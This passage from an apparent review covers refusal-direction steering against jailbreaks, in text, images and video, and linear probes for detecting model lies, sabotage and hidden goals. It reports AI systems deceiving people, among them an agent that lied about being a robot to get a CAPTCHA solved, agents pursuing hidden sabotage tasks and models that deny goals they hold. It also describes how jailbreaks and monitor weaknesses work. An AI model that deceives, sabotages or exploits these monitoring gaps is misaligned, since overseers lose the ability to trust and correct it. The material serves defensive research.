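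Bosco and Srinivasan tested the same principle in Falcon-Mamba, the state-space model into which they had transferred refusal directions from transformers. Their detector is a linear probe that scores each prompt once. If it reports harm, they add the refusal direction for the whole reply. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which three types of jailbreak succeeded, and the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model refused:

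| Method | Prefix injection | Role-play | Fictional framing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Direction added to every request | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Direction added only if the detector fires | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The direction provided all of the protection, and the detector prevented the blanket refusals. But the 12.0% in the last row makes the defence look better than it is, because the detector was trained partly on harmless requests of this kind. With this defence, the model refused 46.3% of harmless requests in a harder collection from another source.

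Bosco and Srinivasan also tried simply returning a fixed refusal message whenever the detector flagged a request. This protected the model as well as steering did, and it refused 47.5% of the harmless requests in the harder collection, about as many as steering. Once a detector has flagged a request as harmful, steering the model toward a refusal adds no security. Steering might still produce a refusal that fits the request better than a standard message, but they present their experiment as a test of the direction, not as a better defence.

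The defence was fairly robust in Falcon-Mamba. When the researchers optimised an adversarial suffix against it, the detector still recognised all 100 prompts, and the attack's success rate fell from 15.0% to 1.0%. The same kind of attack weakened the detector of a transformer. In Mistral 7B, the defence lowered the success rate of prefix injection from 98.0% to 14.0% but did nothing against role-play. The detector never fired on MMLU or TruthfulQA questions, so Falcon-Mamba answered them without steering and its general abilities did not suffer.

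For comparison, Bosco and Srinivasan tested their own version of Lee and colleagues' conditional steering, and it failed badly. Every jailbreak counted as successful, mostly because the steered model produced repetitive nonsense, which the automatic judge did not count as a refusal. Only 9.5% of its replies to harmful requests were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to the direction, which their version estimates from the accumulated residual stream. Lee and colleagues had good results with transformers, so their method may not work on this architecture without adjustment.

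These methods limit the false refusals that steering adds. Reducing those a model already makes is a different task, and it can make jailbreaks more effective. In Falcon-Mamba, a cruder intervention that erased several directions from the residual stream for every request lowered the share of harmless requests refused from 12.0% to 9.0%, but it raised the success rate of role-play jailbreaks from 81.5% to 87.5% and that of fictional framing from 87.0% to 94.5%. Zhao and colleagues' separation of the harmfulness and refusal signals suggests that a more selective method could, in principle, weaken the refusal signal only where the harmfulness signal is low.

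### Learning to refuse without the refusal signal

Conditional steering leaves a model's own refusals as fragile as before, because they still depend on a signal that jailbreaks can suppress. In 2024, Yu and colleagues proposed refusal feature adversarial training to reduce this dependence. Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to respond well despite the attack. This normally requires searching for an effective attack on each training example, which takes a lot of computing. Yu and colleagues instead imitate the effect that many jailbreaks have inside the model. During fine-tuning, they remove the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and train it to refuse anyway.

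During this training, the model can't use the direction to tell when to refuse, so it has to rely on other information in its activations, such as a separate signal for harmfulness. If the training succeeds, the model should still refuse when a jailbreak suppresses the original direction.

Protection seems less likely against jailbreaks that also make a request look harmless to the model, as persuasive rewording sometimes does. The independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found raise a similar doubt, because a model that has learned to refuse without one direction may still depend on another.

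### From text to images and video

Models that accept images or video are usually language models with a vision encoder attached, and they inherit most of their safety training from the language model. Further safety training would require collections of harmful images, which are harder to assemble than harmful text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) asked whether a refusal direction estimated from text alone would also work for images.

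At first, they simply amplified whatever component each activation x already had along the unit vector u of the refusal direction:

x + α (u · x) u

At most layers, this made models refuse to describe unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction carried over. But the models also refused to describe many safe images. At one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them. This happened because images shift activations along the refusal direction regardless of what they show.

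To remove this shift, D'Incà and colleagues fed the models randomly coloured images with no content and subtracted their mean activation. Suppose the coloured images have an average projection of 8, a safe photograph 7 and an unsafe one 10. The first method would push all three toward refusal because their projections are positive. After the subtraction, the safe photograph is at −1 and the unsafe one at 2, so only the unsafe one is on the side of refusal.

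Their full method, MARS, steers only if the corrected projection is positive. It applies the push at a single layer, which it selects with text prompts. The length of the push is the distance from the activation to the nearer of two average activations, one for text requests that the model refused and one for those it answered. The size of the projection cancels out of this calculation, so a safe image whose corrected projection is only slightly positive still gets a full push. This may be one reason the models still refuse some safe images.

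The researchers tested five models on descriptions of safe and unsafe images and on MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions with pictures. Each cell gives the figure before and after steering:

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
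| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Without the correction for images, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. A competing method that does train on harmful images made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of the unsafe images but also 71.1% of the safe ones.

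The method preserved the abilities of four of the five models, though the paper makes this claim in general terms. Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 percentage points on MMMU and 11.1 on a harder version of the benchmark. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the losses to modest over-refusal. If they are right, the test with safe images did not detect the problem, since Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of those.

MARS also worked against jailbreaks, though unevenly. On harmful images with embedded text that encourages the model to comply, MARS raised the share of replies that Llama Guard rated as safe in every model. Across models, that share ranged from 37.4% to 92.0% without MARS and from 79.8% to 99.8% with it. On videos with unsafe content and innocent-looking questions, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

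### Side effects and use in practice

Stronger steering can make a model less safe or less capable. When D'Incà and colleagues applied their method at every layer instead of one, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused less than 1% of the unsafe images, which for Gemma 3 was worse than with no steering. InternVL 3.5 still refused most unsafe images, but its accuracy on the harder exam questions fell from 36.5% to 18.0%. Li and colleagues saw comparable damage when they shifted selected individual entries of activations instead of whole attention heads. LLaMA-7B then gave more true answers than with the usual method, 55.3% against 45.1%, but its loss on web text nearly doubled and its combined score was lower.

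Testing only the intended behaviour would miss such damage. Steering for a purpose unrelated to safety can also weaken a model's refusals, so developers should measure refusal again after any such change.

The clearest evidence that steering has been useful outside research experiments comes from audits, in which developers examine a model for hidden problems. Wang and colleagues write that steering has already helped in alignment audits of frontier models, but they suggest that honesty may be harder to steer than other properties that matter in such audits. They add that their honesty fine-tuning resembles what Anthropic already does. Li and colleagues have published a Llama 2 model with their intervention built in, and Lee and colleagues have published a software toolkit for conditional steering. These releases make wider use easier, but they don't show that any deployed product uses either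 method.

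## Probes that try to detect lies

Developers can also use a direction to monitor a model without changing its output. A linear probe takes little extra compute, because it uses activations that the model produces anyway, and it might detect a lie that nothing in the text reveals. But the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to statements about cities were not lie detectors, because they were applied to sentences that the researchers supplied rather than to the model's own replies. The researchers also labeled the statements only by whether they were true, so the probes couldn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

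The labels for a lie detector therefore have to depend on what the model believes, and perhaps also on its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Other researchers look for lies in the simpler sense of statements the model believes to be false. The two categories overlap only partly, because an actor says false things without deceiving the audience, and a careful choice of true facts can mislead someone.

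### Apollo's deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, used the simplest kind of probe to try to detect strategic deception. They fitted probes to activations from Llama 3.3 70B on two kinds of data. The first was instruction pairs like those of Zou and colleagues, in which the same statement follows an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The second was replies to simple role-playing scenarios.

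The probe scores every token of a reply, and the average is the score of the whole reply. For activations x₁, …, x_n,

reply score = average of (w · x_t + b) = w · (average activation) + b

so it makes no difference whether one averages the scores or the activations. Averaging evens out noise from single tokens, but it can also hide a short lie in a long reply. Suppose deceptive tokens score 4 and honest ones 0. A reply of five deceptive tokens scores 4, but the same five tokens in a reply of 100 give a score of only 0.2.

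The researchers tested the probes on situations quite different from the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit that it did or lie. Another test involved sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities.

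Across the tests, AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The researchers also set a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies and measured recall, the share of deceptive replies the probe caught. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the researchers reported recall of at least 96%. When Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment, they found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%. A mistake of this kind would not affect AUROC, which doesn't use a threshold.

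Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider their probes robust enough to serve as a defence on their own. A probe can respond to a scenario related to deception instead of to a deceptive reply, a known weakness that *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) mentions. For example, a probe might also flag an honest trading bot that admits to insider trading.

Instruction pairs invite a similar confusion, because their labels record what the prompt asked for and not what the model did. Let d_h be the share of replies in which the model lies after an honest instruction, and d_d the share after a deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common, Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the label agrees with whether the model lied in a share

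½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases. A model that never lies when told to be honest, and lies 65% of the time when told to deceive, would give labels that are right 82.5% of the time.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used Google's Gemma 3 models to check what a probe learns from such data. Between 29 and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive contained a correct answer, although the prompt had told the model to give a false one. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on those with false answers. It had apparently learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. Kumar notes that this could still be useful, since an intention to deceive is worth detecting even when the model answers correctly, but the probe can't show whether the model has actually lied.

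The probes also transferred less well in a smaller model. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe on Apollo's role-playing data using Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes fitted on labelled examples from each test reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the activations contained more information than the first probe used.

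Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-playing probe to between 7 and 15 principal components of its training data, which they chose by checking how well each one worked on the test. AUROC rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging. Choosing components this way requires labels, which a real monitor would not have. When a language model instead picked 19 components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, AUROC was 0.881 on the insider-trading test and 0.662 on sandbagging.

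### Rare lies and false alarms

Even with a recall of 95%, most of a probe's alarms can be false if deception is rare. Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be correct.

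In general, if p is the share of responses that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

p r / (p r + (1 − p) f)

The table shows how this share changes under other assumptions:

| Deceptive responses | Recall | False-alarm rate | Caught per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
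| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 1% | 73 | 999 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

When deception is rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than raising recall. Test sets with about as many lies as honest replies make a detector look more useful than it would be in deployment. A detector whose alarms are right 9% of the time can still be useful if someone can check them easily, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to conclude that a model had lied.

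### Other kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, tests lie detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies, all generated by four open models. In five of its seven datasets, prompts elicit the lies, for instance by telling the model to lie or by giving it a reason to, such as a user with a harmful purpose. The other two datasets come from models that the researchers fine-tuned to lie. One of these models has information about the user's gender but denies having it.

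According to Al Zami and colleagues' summary of the results, probes fitted on instruction pairs performed close to chance on most of the datasets. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. A language model that read the transcripts did better overall.

In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows it. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually scored honest replies higher than lies. A similar probe that Al Zami and colleagues fitted at the model's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936, so it usually scored lies higher. But it flagged none of the 139 lies, because they all scored below the usual threshold, which was chosen on ordinary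 chat.

Text is little help in detecting these lies. The sentence "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure that knowledge. They had an AI assistant write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same scripted denial after each question and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups.

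On lies and honest denials with identical wording, this direction had an AUROC of 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and even random directions can detect some of that difference. Still, 97.5% of random directions scored no more than 0.733 in Llama and 0.755 in Mistral. The knowledge direction only narrowly beat the equivalent threshold in Qwen and fell short of it in Gemma, where there were just 34 lies to test.

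Another approach uses role-play to find directions. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had models answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then built probes that used only the main directions along which these characters differed. In two small Llama models, these probes transferred better between datasets than ordinary probes did.

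Al Zami and colleagues added characters that deny what they know, along with honest counterparts, to the set. In Llama 3.3 70B, the difference between deceptive and honest characters, used as a probe, averaged an AUROC of 0.899 on five Liars' Bench datasets, against 0.778 for a probe fitted on instruction pairs at the same layer. But it hardly separated lies from honest denials in the same words. Its AUROC on that test was 0.721, which was within the range of random directions, so it seems to have tracked how a denial is phrased. In Qwen 2.5 72B, it averaged 0.441 on the five datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

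Al Zami and colleagues compared six lie detectors, setting each threshold to flag only 1% of the honest replies in each dataset. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies for any model.

Kumar found equally poor transfer in Gemma 3 27B. A probe fitted on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.460 on deceptive role-play and 0.147 on examples from MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs. These failures support Kumar's conclusion that deception is not a single direction. Kumar also argues for this conclusion on the grounds that the top principal component of the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument is weaker, because the direction along which activations vary most need not be the one that tracks deception. An ordinary linear probe also measures a single direction, and it reached at least 0.998 on the same data.

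Some of the trouble may come from narrow training data. Kumar tested the instruction-pair probe on replies in eight unusual styles, such as poetic, childlike or sarcastic. In the 27-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell from 0.993 on plain replies to an average of 0.485 on the styled ones. A new probe, trained on data that included four of the styles, had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four.

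Varied training probably contributed less to this recovery than it first appears, because Kumar also switched from reading activations at layer 27 to layer 34 in the second experiment. Without varied training, a probe averaged 0.485 on the four unseen styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Varied training raised the layer 34 average to 0.983, so most of the improvement came with the change of layer. The new probe may also still be detecting the instruction to deceive, only more reliably.

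None of these tests use lies designed to evade the probe. Other studies have found that inputs or training aimed at a particular probe can lower its scores while the model continues to deceive.

### Deciding whether a model has lied

A detector's low score on a benchmark is hard to interpret if the labels are doubtful. Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They see this lack of examples as the main obstacle to progress on detectors.

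Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, but it probably doesn't think about what the predator will believe. Similarly, a model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name may simply have learned to respond to that name. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the listener believes. A poker player stops bluffing once the opponent has seen the cards, but a reflex would continue even if the listener already knew the truth.

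Role-play also casts doubt on whether the model is lying in these tests. In one MASK prompt, the model is an agent guarding secret documents, and the president asks whether they are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts that real developers had written. The same problem affects the insider-trading test, where the model plays a bot with an elaborate invented background.

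A model may also think it is following instructions. In an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, a user says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon and asks for only the letter of the answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that meant to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. The researchers have since revised the dataset.

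Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this claim. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, Gemini nearly always went back to its own identity when told to stop role-playing. So when told it was Qwen, Gemini may have sincerely believed it, and its answers would then be mistakes rather than lies. A detector that did not flag them would be right, but the benchmark would count this as a failure.

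Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's beliefs are harder to infer, because its goals are uncertain too and its only action in a conversation is to produce text. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that use tools may be easier to study, because their actions can contradict what they say.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning states a plan to deceive, it is fairly clear that the answer should be labeled deceptive. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to spot the written plan, and it could fail when a model doesn't write its plan down. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently check whether detectors fitted on simple lies also work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that these detectors will fail.

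Cooney and colleagues tried to produce lies with better evidence that the model believed otherwise. They reviewed seven families of models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. They then fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to create 13 new ones. One of these believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine verb form, but if asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

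When the original Qwen models were prompted to lie, the detectors that could not read the models' reasoning, including Apollo's type of probe, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, two earlier methods, including Apollo's, fell to 0.50 and 0.52. A new probe trained on conversations that end with a question such as "did you lie?" still did better than chance, at 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82.

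The last result partly reflects how Cooney and colleagues chose the models, since they had confirmed the models' hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all of the detectors tended to do better on prompted lies in more capable models, so a lack of scale does not explain the probes' poor results. The difficulty seems to be in going from lies that models are prompted to tell to lies that they have learned in training.

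### Truth and the prescribed answer

When a probe fails on a deceptive model, the model may have learned to hide the truth, or may no longer represent it. Jayabahu's 2026 study gives another explanation, based on how researchers choose their training examples.

In Jayabahu's game, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same. If researchers fit a truth probe only on these conversations, the labels can't show which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

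For example, suppose activations have two dimensions. The first is 1 if the secret bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The second represents the prescribed answer in the same way. Two possible probes give these scores:

| Listener | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
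| Rival | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Both probes are perfect on allies. On rivals, the probe along (2, 1) still finds the true bit every time, but the probe along (1, 2) always gets it wrong, even though the activations contain the truth. On rivals, the (1, 2) probe has an AUROC of 0 for truth and 1 for the prescribed answer. These two values always sum to 1 because the two labels are opposites on rivals.

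Jayabahu observed this inversion in a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, after rewarding it for deceiving rivals until it did so on every test. At the last layer, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit when tested on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000. Bürger and colleagues had solved a similar problem by adding negated statements, which let them separate the truth direction from one that reverses under negation.

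Probes fitted on allies don't always invert. Two other models failed to learn the game and gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. Their ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures in other studies. The result shows only that an AUROC below 0.5 is not enough to conclude that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The mixed probe, fitted on both groups, had about twice as many examples. It may also be detecting only a retained copy of the secret bit, since the prompt states it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, the mixed probe was no better than guessing up to layer 16 but perfect in later layers, which makes copying less likely. However, the models did not deceive reliably in this version.

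Fitting a new probe for each situation can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu varied the prompt given to one Llama model and, for one version, compared a new probe with an old one fitted on a different prompt. Both were always right about allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986. A researcher who saw only the new probe might have concluded that the prompt had changed how the model represents the truth.

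The obvious remedy is to include deceptive replies in the training data, but that requires labelled examples of the model's deception, which a developer who has never caught the model lying doesn't have.

### Sabotage and hidden goals

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of probes. The researchers avoid some of the problems with intentions by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Many of these contradict something stated earlier in the same conversation, so any reader can label them without knowing which model is speaking. Others, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, can only be recognised by someone who knows what the model believes. The researchers trained their probes almost entirely on the first kind and tested whether the probes could also detect the second.

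The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them contain a knowing falsehood. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. "No" is a lie if the first answer was honest, and "yes" is a lie if it was false, so a probe can't succeed by recognising only the false first answer or only the word "no". This prevents one kind of aliasing without needing examples of a real model hiding its goals.

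Not all of the probes measure a single direction. The simplest ones average the scores of linear probes from several layers. The largest is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once. To judge a model, the researchers add a question about its behaviour, score the activations once with "yes" as the reply and once with "no", and take the difference between the two scores.

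The main tests involve sabotage. An AI agent works on an ordinary computer task, and in some runs the prompt also tells it to pursue a hidden task that the user did not request. After each step, the agent answers a question, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for, and the probe scores the answer. The best probe AUROC was 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best language models that monitored the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

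These differences are small, but they were larger at a strict threshold. When each detector could flag only 1% of the largest Qwen agent's innocent steps, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than Kimi K3, a large language model used as a monitor. The probe also cost far less to run. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

The comparison covers only monitors that could not see the agent's reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning out because future models may not reveal their plans there, but a monitor that could read it might do better today. They also set each threshold on the test data. In practice, a developer would have to set it in advance, and Liars' Bench shows that a threshold can fail on new data even when the ranking is good.

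False alarms also add up over a long task. If an honest agent takes 50 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, but the researchers say they may still be a problem. On BashArena, the researchers had to use a more specific question, about a hidden side task, to limit false alarms.

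Hollinsworth and colleagues studied lies that can't be detected from the visible text, using seven of Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models and one of their own. They asked each model whether it had a certain goal and compared false denials with honest ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. These results look much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but Cooney and colleagues used balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is a stricter measure than AUROC.

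The researchers also asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This simple method did as well as the largest probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. The tests with these hidden goals are good evidence that information about the lie is available, but they don't show that a probe is needed to extract it.

Despite the word "unverbalized" in the paper's full title, the test does not include lies that the models never put into words. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the models' reasoning. They then removed that reasoning before the probe read the activations, so the probe couldn't rely on a written plan.

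A more natural test used Chinese models that make false statements about politically sensitive topics. The researchers asked them the same 90 questions that Casademunt and colleagues had used. In every model except the smallest, all the probes separated the most deceptive answers from the fully truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers left out answers that fell between these extremes, which probably made the task easier.

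Their own fine-tuned model shows another limit. If the prompt says that the user is a business customer, the model steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company and denies doing so. With other users, it behaves normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the same model told other users it had no such goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The model may not believe it has the goal in those conversations. If so, there is no lie to detect, and an auditor who spoke to it only as an ordinary user would miss the problem even with a perfect lie detector.

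### What laboratories use probes for

The clearest disclosures about probes in deployed systems concern misuse probes, which flag requests or replies that would help someone cause harm, such as instructions for a cyberattack. People can label these by reading the text, without knowing what the model believes. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so success at detecting misuse is weak evidence that a probe can detect lies.

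Anthropic's 2026 work on defences against jailbreaks, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses probes in this way. Mahadik and Skapars describe the usual arrangement as a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute examines everything and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that needs more. Kramár and colleagues' 2026 paper on production probes for Google's Gemini also concerns misuse. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it for design changes that help probes stay accurate on long inputs.

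A cascade can filter out many false alarms. In the earlier example, the probe raised 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose a second classifier confirms 90% of the correct alarms and only 5% of the false ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the probe's. About 86 correct alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms are correct. The second classifier uses more compute, but it processes only about 1% of the responses. This works well for misuse, where the harmful text is available to the second classifier. It would help less with a denial worded exactly like an honest one, because the second classifier would have as little evidence as a human reader.

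Most of what laboratories have published on detecting lies is research. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues compared honesty techniques on Claude models and also tried probes like Apollo's on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Cooney and colleagues report that those probes did poorly. Smith and colleagues note that xAI's risk management framework uses MASK, which measures honesty from a model's answers, not its activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the leading methods for monitoring agents as text-based, and cite OpenAI's review of actions and reasoning as an example. They recommend that developers add probes when they deploy potentially dangerous models, mainly because probes cost much less to run than a second language model that reads every step.

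## How far the original work was driven by curiosity

A researcher may choose a field out of worry about AI and then study something in it simply to find out how it works. So it helps to ask separately why the researchers worked in the area, what they wanted to learn from the project, and whether they foresaw how others would use the result. The researchers who worked on truth and refusal explained much of this in their papers and forum posts. But these sources are not neutral, because authors write introductions partly to persuade reviewers, and often after they know the result.

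### Truth

The work of Burns and colleagues was the closest to applied safety research. They started from the problem that training may reward a model for falsehoods people can't detect, and designed contrast-consistent search as a step towards solving it. They intended it to find out what a model knows when nobody can check its answers. So far the method has not served that purpose. Farquhar and colleagues showed that it can find other features instead of truth, and most later lie detectors went back to labelled data. Much of the follow-up work on contrast-consistent search studies the method itself or how models represent truth.

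Marks and Tegmark also begin with safety. Their introduction gives two examples of models that apparently stated falsehoods despite having the correct information. In an experiment by Perez and colleagues, AI assistants gave more false answers after reading a biography of a less-educated user. In a case OpenAI reported in 2023, an agent based on GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. The agent wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told the person it had impaired vision. Marks and Tegmark write that they want techniques for determining whether a model believes a given statement. They cite the work on latent knowledge by Christiano and colleagues, which Burns and colleagues had taken up.

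However, they say their main goal is to learn whether a model has a unified representation of truth across topics and sentence forms, rather than to measure how well it judges difficult claims. This is a question about how a network is organised, and it would interest someone who had no concern about deception. The goal also explains why they used such easy statements, since a probe's failure on a fact the model doesn't know reveals little about how the model represents truth. But such statements are very different from lies like the one about the CAPTCHA.

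Their third reason was to settle the dispute over whether earlier probes had found truth or something that merely correlated with it. Wanting to resolve such a dispute is common in science and doesn't fit neatly under either curiosity or safety.

The use that Marks and Tegmark foresaw was therefore real but distant. Researchers who later built lie detectors needed quite different training data.

### Refusal

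The refusal project came out of institutions that work to reduce risks from AI. Arditi and Obeso started it in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) and continued it in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS). Arditi and colleagues acknowledge support from AI Safety Support, which helps people enter the field, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on large-scale risks. They also credit Panickssery's 2023 red-teaming proposal, which had a practical purpose from the start.

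The programs and grants behind the project are good evidence about why it could take place, but weaker evidence about what its members found interesting. Someone who mainly enjoys working out how networks function could join the same programs and apply for the same grants. Funders can also support researchers whose motives they don't share, as long as they expect useful results.

The project's question was more open-ended than Panickssery's proposal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the preview from April 2024, describes the group's aim as understanding how chat models implement refusal. The group first looked for a circuit, and no application depended on it. Its plans for further research were also mostly about explanation. The group wanted to know how a model computes the refusal direction from a harmful request, and whether other behaviours learned in fine-tuning, such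 as responses to a hidden trigger, work in the same way.

They did foresee some uses. They hoped that their result would inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models, and that it would encourage developers to find more robust methods of safety training. Yu and colleagues proposed one such method, a form of adversarial training, later in 2024. The group had also started to use the direction to study how jailbreaks work. In the preview, they did not propose steering that depends on the request, or applying the direction to models that process images.

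"Curiosity-driven" describes the refusal project's question well but its setting poorly. The same is true, a little less clearly, of Marks and Tegmark's work. The researchers chose refusal and truth from among all the things a language model represents, in large part for safety reasons, so neither project was pure science that happened to be useful for safety.

### A supervisor's account

In a later comment under the preview, one of the paper's supervisors calls it one of the most influential he has supervised and his most cited from MATS, with more than 400 citations. This suggests the writer is Nanda, in whose stream the group worked, although Gurnee was also a supervisor. The comment probably dates from 2025 or later, because it mentions the writer's shift towards "pragmatic" interpretability.

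The supervisor writes that the paper's influence surprised him. Arditi came up with the single direction as a fallback idea when he used some of his partial results to jailbreak a model. The supervisor already considered it standard wisdom that models represent most concepts with a single direction each, so he didn't expect one more example to matter much.

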